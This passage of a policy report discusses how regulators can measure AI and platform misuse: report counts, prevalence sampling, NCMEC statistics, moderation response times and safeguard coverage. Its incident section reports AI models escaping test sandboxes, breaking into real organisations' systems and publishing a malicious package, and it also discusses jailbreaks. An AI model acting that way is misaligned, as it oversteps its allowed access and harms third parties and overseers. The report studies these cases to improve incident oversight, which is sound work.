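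In Oregon, drug companies can label information they report as a trade secret, and the state must decide whether to overrule them. Companies had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, and more than 10,500 by December 2023. Oregon can publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it, but as of the August 2025 ruling it had never done so.

The drug companies also challenged this power to publish, and Koh and Bea agreed that the challenge failed. Bea noted that Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a public interest exception, so companies couldn't reasonably expect complete secrecy. For the same reason, a regulator should be in a stronger position if it announces which figures it will publish before companies submit them.

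### Security and privacy

When the Australian Federal Court approved X Corp's penalty in May 2026, Wheelahan also barred the public from inspecting two annexes on the court file that contained X Corp's answers to the 2023 notice. X Corp had asked for the order, and eSafety didn't oppose it. Wheelahan found that the annexes described in detail how X detected and prevented the spread of child abuse material, and that offenders might use this information to evade its systems.

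The order lasts until the court changes it. The parties, their lawyers and the courts can still read the annexes, and Australian government officials can disclose the information as part of their duties. eSafety had already published a summary of the answers in October 2023.

The security argument is sound for detection methods, but the order covers all the answers, including plain numbers. Knowing how many safety staff X Corp employed, for example, would help offenders little. Since neither side asked for a narrower order, Wheelahan had little reason to consider withholding the methods and releasing the numbers.

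Some figures would help offenders. If a company disclosed that its tools caught 95% of abusive images but only 40% of abusive text, offenders would know to use text. A single rate for the whole service would help them much less. Staff numbers can also reveal weak spots when they are broken down. The largest platforms in the EU, for example, must publish how many moderators they have for each official language. The EU evidently thinks the public benefit outweighs this risk.

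Privacy rarely justifies withholding a large total, but small totals can identify people. Nomi confirmed two CSEA reports in three months. If eSafety had broken these down by country, month and each child's age, someone who knew one of the families might have worked out who was involved. Statistical agencies handle this by merging small groups or publishing "fewer than five" instead of the exact number, and a regulator could do the same.

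### Confidential, delayed or aggregated reporting

One way to address all these objections is to let companies report only to the regulator. Competitors and offenders then learn nothing from the reports, and the regulator can ask for more detail, such as an error rate for each detection tool. SB 53 treats summaries of internal risks this way. But parents can't compare services, and outsiders can't tell whether the regulator has acted on a bad figure.

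Confidentiality also doesn't remove the free speech problem. California argued that the assessments of harm to children it required from companies were confidential reports to the state, and the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny anyway.

American law gives the regulator a reason to collect the figures and publish them itself. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. But it suggested that the state could publish the same information from forms the fundraisers filed. Koh relied on this case to argue that courts should generally be more lenient about reports to the government than about statements companies must make to the public. An American state that copied eSafety's notices would therefore probably face less legal risk than one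 that ordered companies to post figures on their own websites, as AB 2013 does with training data.

A second reply is to delay publication. This suits information that becomes less dangerous over time, such as a description of a hole in a filter that the company has since fixed. Counts and response times don't need a delay beyond the time the regulator takes to check them. Delay makes disclosures about AI less useful, because companies replace their models so often. eSafety's companion report came out soon enough to be useful, but the FTC's chatbot study may describe products that no longer exist. A delay also wouldn't defeat a compelled-speech claim, since the company would still have to report.

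The third reply is to publish only aggregated figures, as California will do with its yearly totals of AI incidents. But combining companies' figures hides the companies that readers most need to know about. If four companies took a median of 1, 2, 3 and 200 hours to deal with reports, the median of those four figures would be 2.5 hours, and readers would not learn that one company took more than a week.

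Combining figures within a company works better. A six-month median for each service protects individual users and reveals little about particular tools, but it shows which companies are slow to respond. Regulators could publish counts and response times this way, receive error rates for individual tools in confidence, and keep detection methods secret. A company that wanted to withhold any other figure should have to explain who could misuse it and how.

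## Counting misuse reports and incidents

A count of misuse reports is one of the easiest figures for a regulator to demand, since most companies have one and few could call it a trade secret. But it measures only how often people reported harm, which may be very different from how often harm happened.

### How harmful uses turn into reports

The number of reports depends on three things:

Reports = harmful uses × chance that a person or tool notices × chance that a noticed case leads to a report

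Suppose two chatbot companies, A and B, each have 10 million users. In six months, people misuse A's service 100,000 times. Somebody notices 10% of cases, and 10% of those lead to a report, so A receives 1,000 reports, covering 1% of the misuse. People misuse B's service only 20,000 times, but B has better detection tools and a clear report button. Somebody notices 40% of cases, and half of those lead to a report, so B receives 4,000 reports, covering 20% of the misuse. A newspaper that ranked the two companies by reports would call B the more dangerous, even though people misuse its service a fifth as often.

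Trends can mislead in the same way. If A halved its harmful uses to 50,000 and added a report button that raised the share reported from 1% to 3%, its report count would rise from 1,000 to 1,500 even though the service had become safer.

The formula also assumes that every report is genuine. Mistaken reports come on top, and there can be a lot of them.

Users may rarely report misuse in private chats with a bot. When eSafety asked Google about its chatbot Gemini in the 2024 round on terrorism, Google said it had received 258 user reports of suspected dangerous AI-generated content, including terrorist material, and 86 of suspected AI-generated CSEA. eSafety noted that Google couldn't say how many of these it had confirmed. These are very small numbers for a service of Gemini's size. Misuse may have been rare, but users who ask for illegal images and receive them also have no reason to report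 them.

### eSafety's 11.5 million reports

In the first round of periodic notices, companies told eSafety that users had sent them almost 11.5 million reports of child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) worldwide between June and December 2024. Meta's four services received about 8.9 million of these and Snapchat about 1.4 million. *The first regular report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (eSafety, 2025) warned that a high number doesn't necessarily mean more CSEA. Meta's total combines four services with many users, and Meta may also have made reporting easier.

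The companies also counted different things. Meta counted reports under its policy on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity, which covers some material that eSafety wouldn't call CSEA. Snap counted every unique report from a user. WhatsApp had no category for CSEA reports, so it counted accounts that it had banned for suspected CSEA and that a user had reported in the previous 30 days, which came to about 811,000 for its messaging service. WhatsApp's total therefore leaves out user reports in which moderators found nothing wrong, while Snap's includes them.

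The low numbers are even harder to believe. Google Messages, the texting app on many Android phones, received no CSEA reports at all, and Google Chat and Google Meet received one each. Google Messages had no way to report CSEA from inside the app at the time. Google later added a form, which eSafety described as "lengthy and complicated", but eSafety reported that the count for July to December 2025 was still zero worldwide. The difficulty of the form is a much more likely explanation for that zero than an absence of abuse.

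A count can also fall because a company can no longer see what its users send. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has found that the spread of end-to-end encryption contributed to a fall in the number of reports it receives.

eSafety's arithmetic needs checking, because it gave a total of 374,261 reports from users in Australia while the figures for individual services in its chart add up to about 80,000.

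### Denominators

eSafety's figures show why a count needs a denominator, such as the number of users. Snapchat received more reports from Australian users than Facebook did (27,796 against 24,900), although Facebook received nearly five times as many worldwide. Snapchat may have a bigger problem in Australia, or it may simply have more young users there. Nobody can tell without the number of users of each service in each country.

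However, a denominator can't correct for differences in how much of the harm people report. In the example above, A received 10 reports per 100,000 users and B received 40, but the true rates of harmful use were 1,000 and 200 per 100,000. Dividing by users didn't change the ranking because the companies were the same size.

A company can also choose a denominator that makes its rate look low. Most people send a chatbot many messages, and only a few would be harmful even for a user in serious trouble, so a rate per message will usually be lower than a rate per user. A regulator should therefore specify one denominator for every company.

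### Prevalence sampling

A better way to measure how much harm occurs is to take a random sample of all activity on the service, reported or not. Trained reviewers label each item as harmful or not, and the share labeled harmful is the estimated prevalence.

Suppose developer A's users have 100 million conversations in six months, and reviewers find 10 harmful ones in a random sample of 10,000. The prevalence is about 0.1%, which implies about 100,000 harmful conversations. If A received 1,000 reports, about 1% of harmful conversations led to one. The regulator then knows that A has a serious problem and that its reporting system misses nearly all harmful conversations.

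Social media companies have used this method for years. Facebook samples views of content instead of posts, because millions of people may see one post while nobody sees another. It estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views in the third quarter of 2020 were of hate speech. YouTube estimated that 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views in the fourth quarter were of videos that broke its rules. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Facebook's covers only hate speech, YouTube's covers every kind of violation, and each company applied its own rules.

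Sampling works poorly for rare harms unless the sample is very large. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 conversations will contain 10 harmful ones on average, but by chance it could easily contain from 4 to 17. A company couldn't tell from two such samples whether harm had fallen by a third. It can get a more precise estimate by drawing extra conversations from those its tools have flagged, then adjusting for the over-sampling.

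Privacy is the main objection, since somebody has to read a sample of private chats. Companies could remove names and other identifying details first, but a long conversation with a companion chatbot may still identify the user. For text, reading a sample of several thousand conversations seems justified to learn how common the most serious harms are, but it is harder to justify for minor rule-breaking.

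### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI published estimates of this kind in October 2025, without any regulator ordering it to. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), in a given week:

| Possible sign | Share of active users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
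| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. Some users appear in more than one row. In the row on suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages includes implicit ones too.

These figures are much more informative than a count of reports, since few people in crisis would report their own conversations. But detecting such rare conversations automatically is hard. OpenAI compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning. A tool that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Publishing the number of flagged users would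 then overstate the problem more than sevenfold. To correct this, people have to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations.

People also disagree about these conversations. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable. A regulator tracking the trend could ask a company that changes its method to apply both the old and new methods to the same period, so that readers can see how much of any change in the figures comes from the method.

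The estimates also measure users' distress, not the chatbot's mistakes. OpenAI said an update to its model had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in live conversations by 65 to 80%, depending on the subject. It didn't publish the rate before or after the update. A fall from 10% to 3% and a fall from 1% to 0.3% are both 70% reductions, but the first leaves ten times as many bad replies.

### The rise in AI reports to NCMEC

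US law requires companies to report suspected child abuse material that they find on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, when it began tracking them, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These totals alone do not show that AI-generated abuse images increased at the same rate.

Most of the increase came from Amazon, which compared its AI training data with a database of known abuse images and reported the matches. Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports NCMEC received in the first half of 2025, and that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for AI-generated images, old images in training data,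 and users who typed illegal requests.

Many of Amazon's reports may not have concerned abuse material. The company told reporters that it deliberately set its scanning threshold low, which "yields a high percentage of false positives", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Pfefferkorn reports that NCMEC learned this only in January 2026.

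The New York Times published the figures in July 2025 under a headline about a flood of AI-generated images, and the press release for a US Senate bill cited the article. The mistaken impression lasted until January 2026, when Bloomberg reporters discovered the real explanation for the figures.

NCMEC has since broken down the 2025 total in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026):

| Type of report | Number |
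|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no information that police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without typing a prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | Over 133,000 |
| Users uploading images and prompts to try to generate abuse material | Over 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
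| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Other, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

The rows don't add up to 1.5 million, partly because NCMEC rounded most of them down. About 182,000 reports, or 12% of the total, concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make or alter such material with AI.

There was probably still a real increase. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total was about 400,000, six times the 2024 total. Even that comparison may understate the growth, because Amazon's AI division sent NCMEC 30,759 reports in 2024. If it marked all of them as AI-related, other companies sent only about 36,000 that year, and their reports rose elevenfold. But part of that growth came from companies improving their detection. OpenAI sent NCMEC about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, according to MediaPost, citing Wired.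 OpenAI's users may have misused its services more, but the company also had more users and may have checked their uploads more thoroughly.

Both totals still circulate. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gave the lower one in November, apparently leaving out Amazon's reports. It also noted that a report is a tip and does not correspond to one victim or one image.

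Amazon and NCMEC blame each other for the lack of detail in Amazon's reports. Amazon says it warned NCMEC when it set up the reporting channel in 2024 that its reports wouldn't contain enough information to act on, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it is working on a more detailed form, but that the form's usefulness depends on what companies choose to provide. Both have a point, so a regulator that wants a usable count should put separate boxes on the form for images in training data, users' requests and the model's output, and require companies to fill them in.

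Other AI companies also often submit reports with too little detail. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists Character.AI's parent company and xAI among 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence happened. NCMEC said that xAI's and Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

A rising count can also be more accurate than the lower one it replaces. In 2024 the US Congress passed the REPORT Act, which required companies to report child sex trafficking to NCMEC as well. Online platforms sent 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and considers the new figure more realistic. Trafficking almost certainly did not become twelve times more common in two years, so the old figure must have missed most cases.

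The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, counts images it has identified as AI-generated child sexual abuse, which is closer to measuring the harm itself. It found 6,310 in the first half of 2026 and 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The 40% increase in the title compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high in 2026. The count doesn't depend on what companies report, but it does depend on where and how hard the IWF looks.

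### Banned accounts

AI developers more often publish the number of accounts they have banned. Anthropic, for example, has published half-yearly totals of banned accounts and appeals. Such a total shows that the company enforces its rules, but it is a poor measure of misuse, because one person may lose five accounts while another sends thousands of harmful requests from a single account. The total also rises when a company tightens its rules or removes a batch of spam accounts. It would be more useful if companies split it by the reason for the ban and reported how many bans they reversed on appeal.

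Companies often give no number for rare and dangerous misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked "multiple accounts" that had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). This could mean 3 accounts or 300. An exact number would help a regulator see whether such attempts are becoming more common.

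### What counts as an incident

Incidents are much rarer than misuse reports, so their total depends heavily on what counts as one. Anthropic's disclosures in the summer of 2026 are a good example because the company explained in detail what it had counted.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began searching records of its own cybersecurity tests two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside testing company's environment had mistakenly given them access.

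The three incidents happened in six test runs. Four runs attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted them as one incident. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems and then used stolen login details to enter a security company's database. Anthropic counted this as one incident too.

On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its search in July had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from other kinds of tests and from training. It found no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not cover milder incidents.

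Anthropic left out two other sets of events. The first came from a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic planned to assess this test separately because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The second set consisted of cases in which models made use of badly configured sandboxes (isolated test environments) without compromising anything outside them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions these sandbox cases but doesn't give their number.

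| Rule for counting | Anthropic's total |
|---|---|
| Somebody died or was injured | None known |
| Break-ins to outside systems during tests with accidental internet access | 4 |
| The same, plus the UK institute's test | 5 |
| Test runs in which the four break-ins happened | 7 |
| All of the above, plus models' use of badly configured sandboxes | Not published |

All of these totals are defensible. The top row roughly matches the threshold in California's SB 53 for loss of control of a model. The bottom row is the most useful for preventing the next incident because it includes near misses. For example, the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, it said it had paused another unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox, according to KQED.

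Counting incidents by cause would be less stable. In July, Anthropic judged that its three incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' behaviour. By September it had decided that the models had ignored evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. If a law had required companies to count only incidents caused by misaligned models, Anthropic's count would have risen from zero to at least three in six weeks. It is better to count incidents by what happened, such as a break-in, and to record the cause separately so that the company can revise it.

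### Who noticed and who was told

Anthropic's incidents also show how much a count depends on searching. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic itself found them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, when the earliest was about six months old. A developer that never searched its records could have truthfully reported zero known incidents. Regulators should therefore ask companies how many records they searched and how, as well as how many incidents they found.

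Anthropic said it had notified the testing company, the affected organisations and the team that runs the software library where the model published its package. It also agreed to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. None of these is a regulator. Anthropic may have informed one privately, but its accounts of the incidents don't mention it.

California probably didn't require a report, since the state decided that even the OpenAI hack, which involved around 700 AI agents according to Pho, fell below SB 53's threshold. LawAI was less certain, calling it "far from clear" whether the hack triggered the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois. State officials and specialist lawyers read the same definition differently, so two developers could easily do so too, and their totals wouldn't be comparable. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law,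 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

On 9 October, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the White House was introducing a reporting requirement after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. These may not be the four test incidents, because Anthropic's summaries of those don't mention government systems.

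### Crash reports and missing mileage

The United States already has a mandatory incident count for another kind of AI. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required car makers and operators to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. Crashes involving driver assistance must be reported only if they are serious, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag. Minor crashes involving driverless cars must be reported too, but since June 2025 only if they cause more than US$1,000 of property damage.

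These thresholds are far lower than SB 53's, and NHTSA receives enough reports to look for patterns. But the order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drove with the system switched on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A company with 10 crashes in 2 million miles looks safer in the published totals than one with 50 crashes in 50 million miles, even though its crash rate is five times as high.

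In NHTSA's first figures, released in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes reported over about ten months. Tesla had a very large number of cars with such systems, but its cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while some rivals may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. Like company B in the earlier example, Tesla may have looked worse partly because it detected a larger share of its crashes.

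Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, voluntarily publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers. A company with a poor safety record has no reason to publish its mileage voluntarily.

AI developers would need a measure of exposure, like the miles driven used to calculate car crash rates. For agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, it could be the number of tasks or hours of work in which the agent could reach outside systems. The rate depends heavily on which work is counted. Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first reviewed led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. Across all 481 million transcripts in its wider search, the seven runs come to about 1 in 69 million. The first rate is more informative, because most of the 481 million transcripts came from work in which the model was probably never in a position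 to attack anyone. SB 53 doesn't require developers to include either kind of figure in an incident report.

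## Measuring how fast a company responds

Response time is the time between a defined start, such as a user's report, and a defined end, such as a moderator's decision. It shows how long people waited for a company to act, which a count of misuse reports does not. Every published figure depends on the start and end points, which cases the company includes and how it combines them into one number. In eSafety's August 2025 report on child sexual exploitation and abuse, the companies explained many of these choices in notes to their figures.

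### When the clock starts

eSafety had already tried to standardise the clock. In its 2024 notices about terrorism, it told companies to measure from the time a user made a report to the time of a decision, including a decision to do nothing. The companies used different methods anyway, as eSafety acknowledged.

For CSEA, most companies measured response time from the user's report. WhatsApp measured it from entry into the queue for human review and added an assumed 24 hours, so its estimate of 27 hours and 1 minute is an upper limit. The true figure could be as low as three hours.

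WhatsApp seems to have added the 24 hours for private messaging but not for Channels, its broadcasting feature. The Channels median was 16 hours and 20 minutes, which is too short to include them. In the part WhatsApp measured, messaging was about five times as fast as Channels, but it looks much slower in the published figures because of the added 24 hours.

A company can also measure response time from when one team passes a report to another. Google said that its child safety team took a median of 30 to 60 minutes to deal with a report after receiving it from a general queue. This figure leaves out time spent in the general queue, so a report that waited two days there and another hour with the child safety team would be recorded as taking one hour.

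eSafety also asked for the time from an automated flag to a moderator's decision. On Snapchat this took a median of 3 minutes, against 1 hour and 30 minutes for user reports. On Microsoft's OneDrive it was the other way round: 14 hours and 20 minutes for flags, and about two and a half hours for user reports. Combining the two would hide these differences.

Starting at the upload gives a third result. Facebook's median time from upload to removal was 162 days, but Meta explained that this included sweeps of content more than seven years old. An image uploaded in 2018 would count as taking six years to remove if a tool found it in 2024 and Meta removed it ten minutes later. That is a fair measure of how long the image was available to other users, but a poor measure of how fast the moderators worked.

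### When the clock stops

Meta and Snap measured response time up to the moderator's decision, while Microsoft also counted the time the company took to act on the content. This usually adds very little. For automated flags, Microsoft said that action typically followed the decision within seconds.

The choice has more effect on which cases the company counts. If the clock stops only when the company removes something or bans someone, the figure leaves out reports that moderators reject. WhatsApp's median covers only accounts that it banned. Google's clock ran until a moderator had decided and "an enforcement action was taken", so its figure may leave out rejected reports too.

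For automated flags in iCloud email, Apple measured response time up to when someone last modified the case in its internal system. If an employee corrected a typo a week after the decision, the response time would grow by a week. Apple's median of 16 hours and 24 minutes was the longest of any service for automated flags, but some of that time may have come after the decision.

### Which cases count

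eSafety asked only about reports that human moderators reviewed. This is a sensible restriction, because automated decisions can be nearly instant. In the terrorism round, Google said that YouTube's automated review of a user's flag took 15 minutes and that flags referred to a person took about 4.4 hours. If machines settled most flags, a combined median would be close to 15 minutes and would reveal nothing about the wait for a human.

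YouTube's 4.4-hour figure came from a study that Google completed in July 2022, before the reporting period began, and it covered every kind of rule-breaking, not just terrorism.

Some medians are based on very few reports. Google Meet's median for CSEA was 99 hours and 12 minutes, the slowest of any service, but it came from a single report. Google described the case as a highly complex one of suspected grooming and said that nobody should treat the time as typical. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to Google Chat, whose median of 54 minutes also came from one report.

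A combined median response time can be short even when a company handles suicide reports slowly, because it also counts many quick spam decisions. Combining a fast service with a slow one can have the same effect. A regulator should therefore ask for a separate figure for each serious subject.

### Which comparisons hold

The table shows some of the worldwide medians for user reports of CSEA from June to December 2024.

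| Service | Median | Reports | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | 33 minutes | 46,900 | User's report | Moderator's decision |
| Google Chat | 54 minutes | 1 | User's report | Decision and enforcement |
| Discord | 58 minutes | 86,990 | User's report | Action on the report |
| Snapchat | 1 hour 30 minutes | 1,361,148 | User's report | Moderator's decision |
| Instagram | 8 hours 58 minutes | 2,100,000 | User's report | Moderator's decision |
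| Facebook | 11 hours 46 minutes | 6,700,000 | User's report | Moderator's decision |
| WhatsApp Channels | 16 hours 20 minutes | 8,656 | Case joins queue | Enforcement |
| WhatsApp messaging | 27 hours 1 minute | 811,208 | Case joins queue, plus 24 hours | Enforcement |
| Google Meet | 99 hours 12 minutes | 1 | User's report | Decision and enforcement |

Threads almost certainly responded to reports faster than Facebook. Meta runs both and calculated both figures in the same way, and Threads was also much faster for reports from Australian users. This doesn't mean Threads had better moderators, since Facebook received about 140 times as many reports.

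Threads was probably faster than WhatsApp too. Even if WhatsApp's reports reached the queue instantly, its median would be about three hours. The comparison is still uncertain because WhatsApp left out reports that didn't lead to a ban, which may take more or less time than the others.

It is impossible to tell whether WhatsApp was slower than Facebook, because Facebook's 11 hours and 46 minutes falls between WhatsApp's lowest and highest possible medians.

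Whether Snapchat or Instagram responded faster depends on which users the figures cover, even though the two companies timed their responses in similar ways and had plenty of reports. Snapchat was about six times as fast worldwide, but for Australian users Instagram took 1 hour and 13 minutes and Snapchat took 3 hours and 16 minutes.

A service's response time for one type of content may not apply to another. Threads was the fastest service for CSEA, but its median in the earlier terrorism round was 56.3 hours. In that round, Telegram timed its responses as eSafety had asked and reported 15 to 18 hours. WhatsApp reported about 25 hours but had measured at most an hour and a half of that. Telegram may therefore have been many times slower than WhatsApp, even though it reported a shorter time.

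Comparing a service with its own past is easier, as long as the company hasn't changed its method. For example, Snapchat's median response time for CSEA reports fell to 11 minutes in the first half of 2025.

### How a median hides slow cases

Suppose a chatbot company receives ten reports about self-harm. Moderators close six of them after 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes, and two more after 24 hours. The other two have been open for five days when the reporting period ends.

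The median is the middle value when the cases are sorted by response time. If the company leaves out the two open reports, the median of the other eight is 45 minutes. If it counts them as the two longest waits, the median is 55 minutes. Either way, the company can advertise a response time of under an hour, although four of the ten people waited a day or more.

| Summary figure | Closed reports only | All ten reports |
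|---|---|---|
| Median | 45 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Mean | 6 hours 26 minutes | At least 29 hours |
| Closed within an hour | 75% | 60% |
| Closed within 24 hours | 100% | 80% |
| Longest wait | 24 hours | At least five days |

Leaving out open reports makes the company look better on every line of the table. It also gives the company an incentive to leave slow reports open. If moderators closed the two old reports, the median for closed reports would rise from 45 to 55 minutes. If they had closed only the four quickest reports and ignored the other six, the median would have been 25 minutes.

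Meta and WhatsApp told eSafety that they rank reports by priority and reorder them as new ones arrive. This gets urgent cases to moderators first, but a low-priority report could keep falling behind newer ones and wait a long time, and the median response time would barely change.

The CSEA material that Discord detected was available to users for a median of zero minutes, because Discord's tools caught more than half of it before other users could see it. The median would have been zero whether the rest was visible for an hour or for months.

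The mean would reveal slow cases, but a single very old report can dominate it, and nobody can calculate it exactly while reports are still open. A better method is to follow every report received during the period until, say, 30 days after the period ends. The company would then publish the share it closed within an hour, a day and a week, and the number still open. This would delay the figures by a month, which seems acceptable.

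A regulator needs to label precisely whichever figure it chooses. In its press release on the terrorism round, eSafety said that "on average" Reddit took 1.3 days to respond and Threads took 2.5, but these were medians and covered only reports from Australia. Worldwide, Reddit took 2.6 days and Threads 2.3, so which company was slower depended on which reports eSafety counted. Free, a French internet provider, reported a "medium time" of 48 hours for the 1,334 notices it received under the Digital Services Act. That could mean a median or a mean, though such a round number looks more like a target than either.

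### Clocks for AI developers

The best-documented response times come from social media and messaging services. eSafety's notice to Google covered YouTube, Google Drive and the chatbot Gemini, but eSafety's table of response times for terrorism omits Gemini. eSafety's report on the AI companion companies contains no response times. AI developers need to measure at least three response times, two of which have no close equivalent on a social network.

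**From a misuse report to action on the account.** The clock should start when a user, an outside body or an automated tool reports misuse, and stop when the company restricts the account or decides not to. Companies should report automated flags separately, because most cases will probably begin with one. When a report concerns the chatbot's behaviour, such as a sexual reply to a child, there may be no account to ban, so the clock should stop when someone decides whether the reply broke the company's rules.

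OpenAI's help page on the Digital Services Act says that it aims to answer users' queries "in a timely and proportionate manner", which gives a regulator nothing to measure. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that the company sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC and received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026. It would be useful to publish, alongside these counts, how long OpenAI took to report material to NCMEC after detecting it and how long it took to answer emergency requests.

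**Time from discovering a jailbreak to fixing it.** Users and testers regularly find prompts, often called jailbreaks, that make a model ignore its rules. Software companies have long tracked how quickly they fix security flaws, and this metric would do the same for jailbreaks. The clock should start when the company first receives a credible report or its own testers find the problem. If 50 people report the same jailbreak, it counts as one case.

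The end of a response is harder to define than the start. A company might block the exact wording of a prompt within hours, then find that a paraphrase still works. It could report both the time to its first protective step and the time to a fix that passes a new test with varied prompts. The fix also has to reach every version of the model that customers use, including older ones that businesses have built into their products. If the company has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, and the case may never close.

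Open cases matter even more for jailbreaks than for user reports, because the jailbreaks that are hardest to fix are likely to stay open longest. Chub AI, for example, made no changes after its red-teaming. If its testers found any weaknesses, all of them would count as open cases, and there would be no fixed cases from which to calculate a median.

**Time from an incident to telling the authorities.** The law already sets deadlines for this, such as California's 15 days, but they run from when the developer discovers the incident, not from when it happens. Suppose a model breaks into another company's system on 1 March, the developer discovers this on 1 June, and it tells the state on 10 June. The developer has met California's deadline with six days to spare, although 101 days have passed since the break-in.

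A developer should record when an incident happened, when it discovered the incident and when it told the authorities. The time from incident to discovery shows how well the developer monitors its systems, and the time from discovery to notification shows how promptly it reports. A developer that took about six months to notice a break-in by its own model, as Anthropic did in one case, could look prompt if it disclosed only the second interval.

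Developers may object that they can't investigate an incident properly in a few days. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms deal with this by keeping the first notice short. The Council of the EU explains that the notice should contain only the most significant information, so that firms aren't overburdened while still handling the incident. Response time for AI incidents could likewise be measured up to a short first notice, with a separate deadline for the full report.

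### What speed leaves out

A quick response may still be inadequate. eSafety did not consider Nomi's seven-day suspensions for CSEA prompts appropriate, but Nomi would have had an excellent response time if it had imposed them within a minute. Companies should therefore report what action they took as well as how long it took.

Fast decisions can also be wrong. Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 reports of sexual chats with children. The first closes them in a median of 20 minutes and gets 200 wrong, some by dismissing real abuse and others by banning innocent users. The second takes a median of three hours and gets 20 wrong. A ranking by speed would rank the first company higher. A company could also reject every report automatically and have a median response time of a few seconds.

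Appeals reveal some of these mistakes, but mostly wrongful bans. Someone whose report the company wrongly dismissed may never learn of the decision. To find the other mistakes, the company could have a second moderator review a random sample of closed reports without seeing the first decision. It could then publish how often the two moderators disagreed, along with its response time.

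## Measuring safeguards, and proposals for a standard set

Response times and counts of misuse reports leave out harm that nobody noticed, so a regulator also needs figures on the safeguards, such as how much of the service they check and how often they make mistakes.

### Coverage

eSafety published the share of each companion company's models that had a check, which gives a rarely used model as much weight as the main one. The share of traffic is a better measure. It is the number of messages that a tool checked, divided by all messages.

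Anthropic disclosed a gap in its bioweapon filter coverage in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted eleven months, which works out to about 12 million exchanges a month. A monthly coverage figure for each group of users would have shown it within weeks. A single company-wide figure might have hidden it. If the company handled 10 billion exchanges a month, for example, 12 million unchecked ones would lower coverage only from 100% to 99.9%.

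When companies report the share of traffic they check, the total has to include traffic they have decided not to check. Otherwise a company could exempt contractors or business customers and still report 100%. Companies should also report checks made before the user sees a reply separately from those made hours later, which can't stop the reply.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

A tool's precision, recall and false-positive rate show how well it works, which its coverage does not. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful conversations that the tool flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags.

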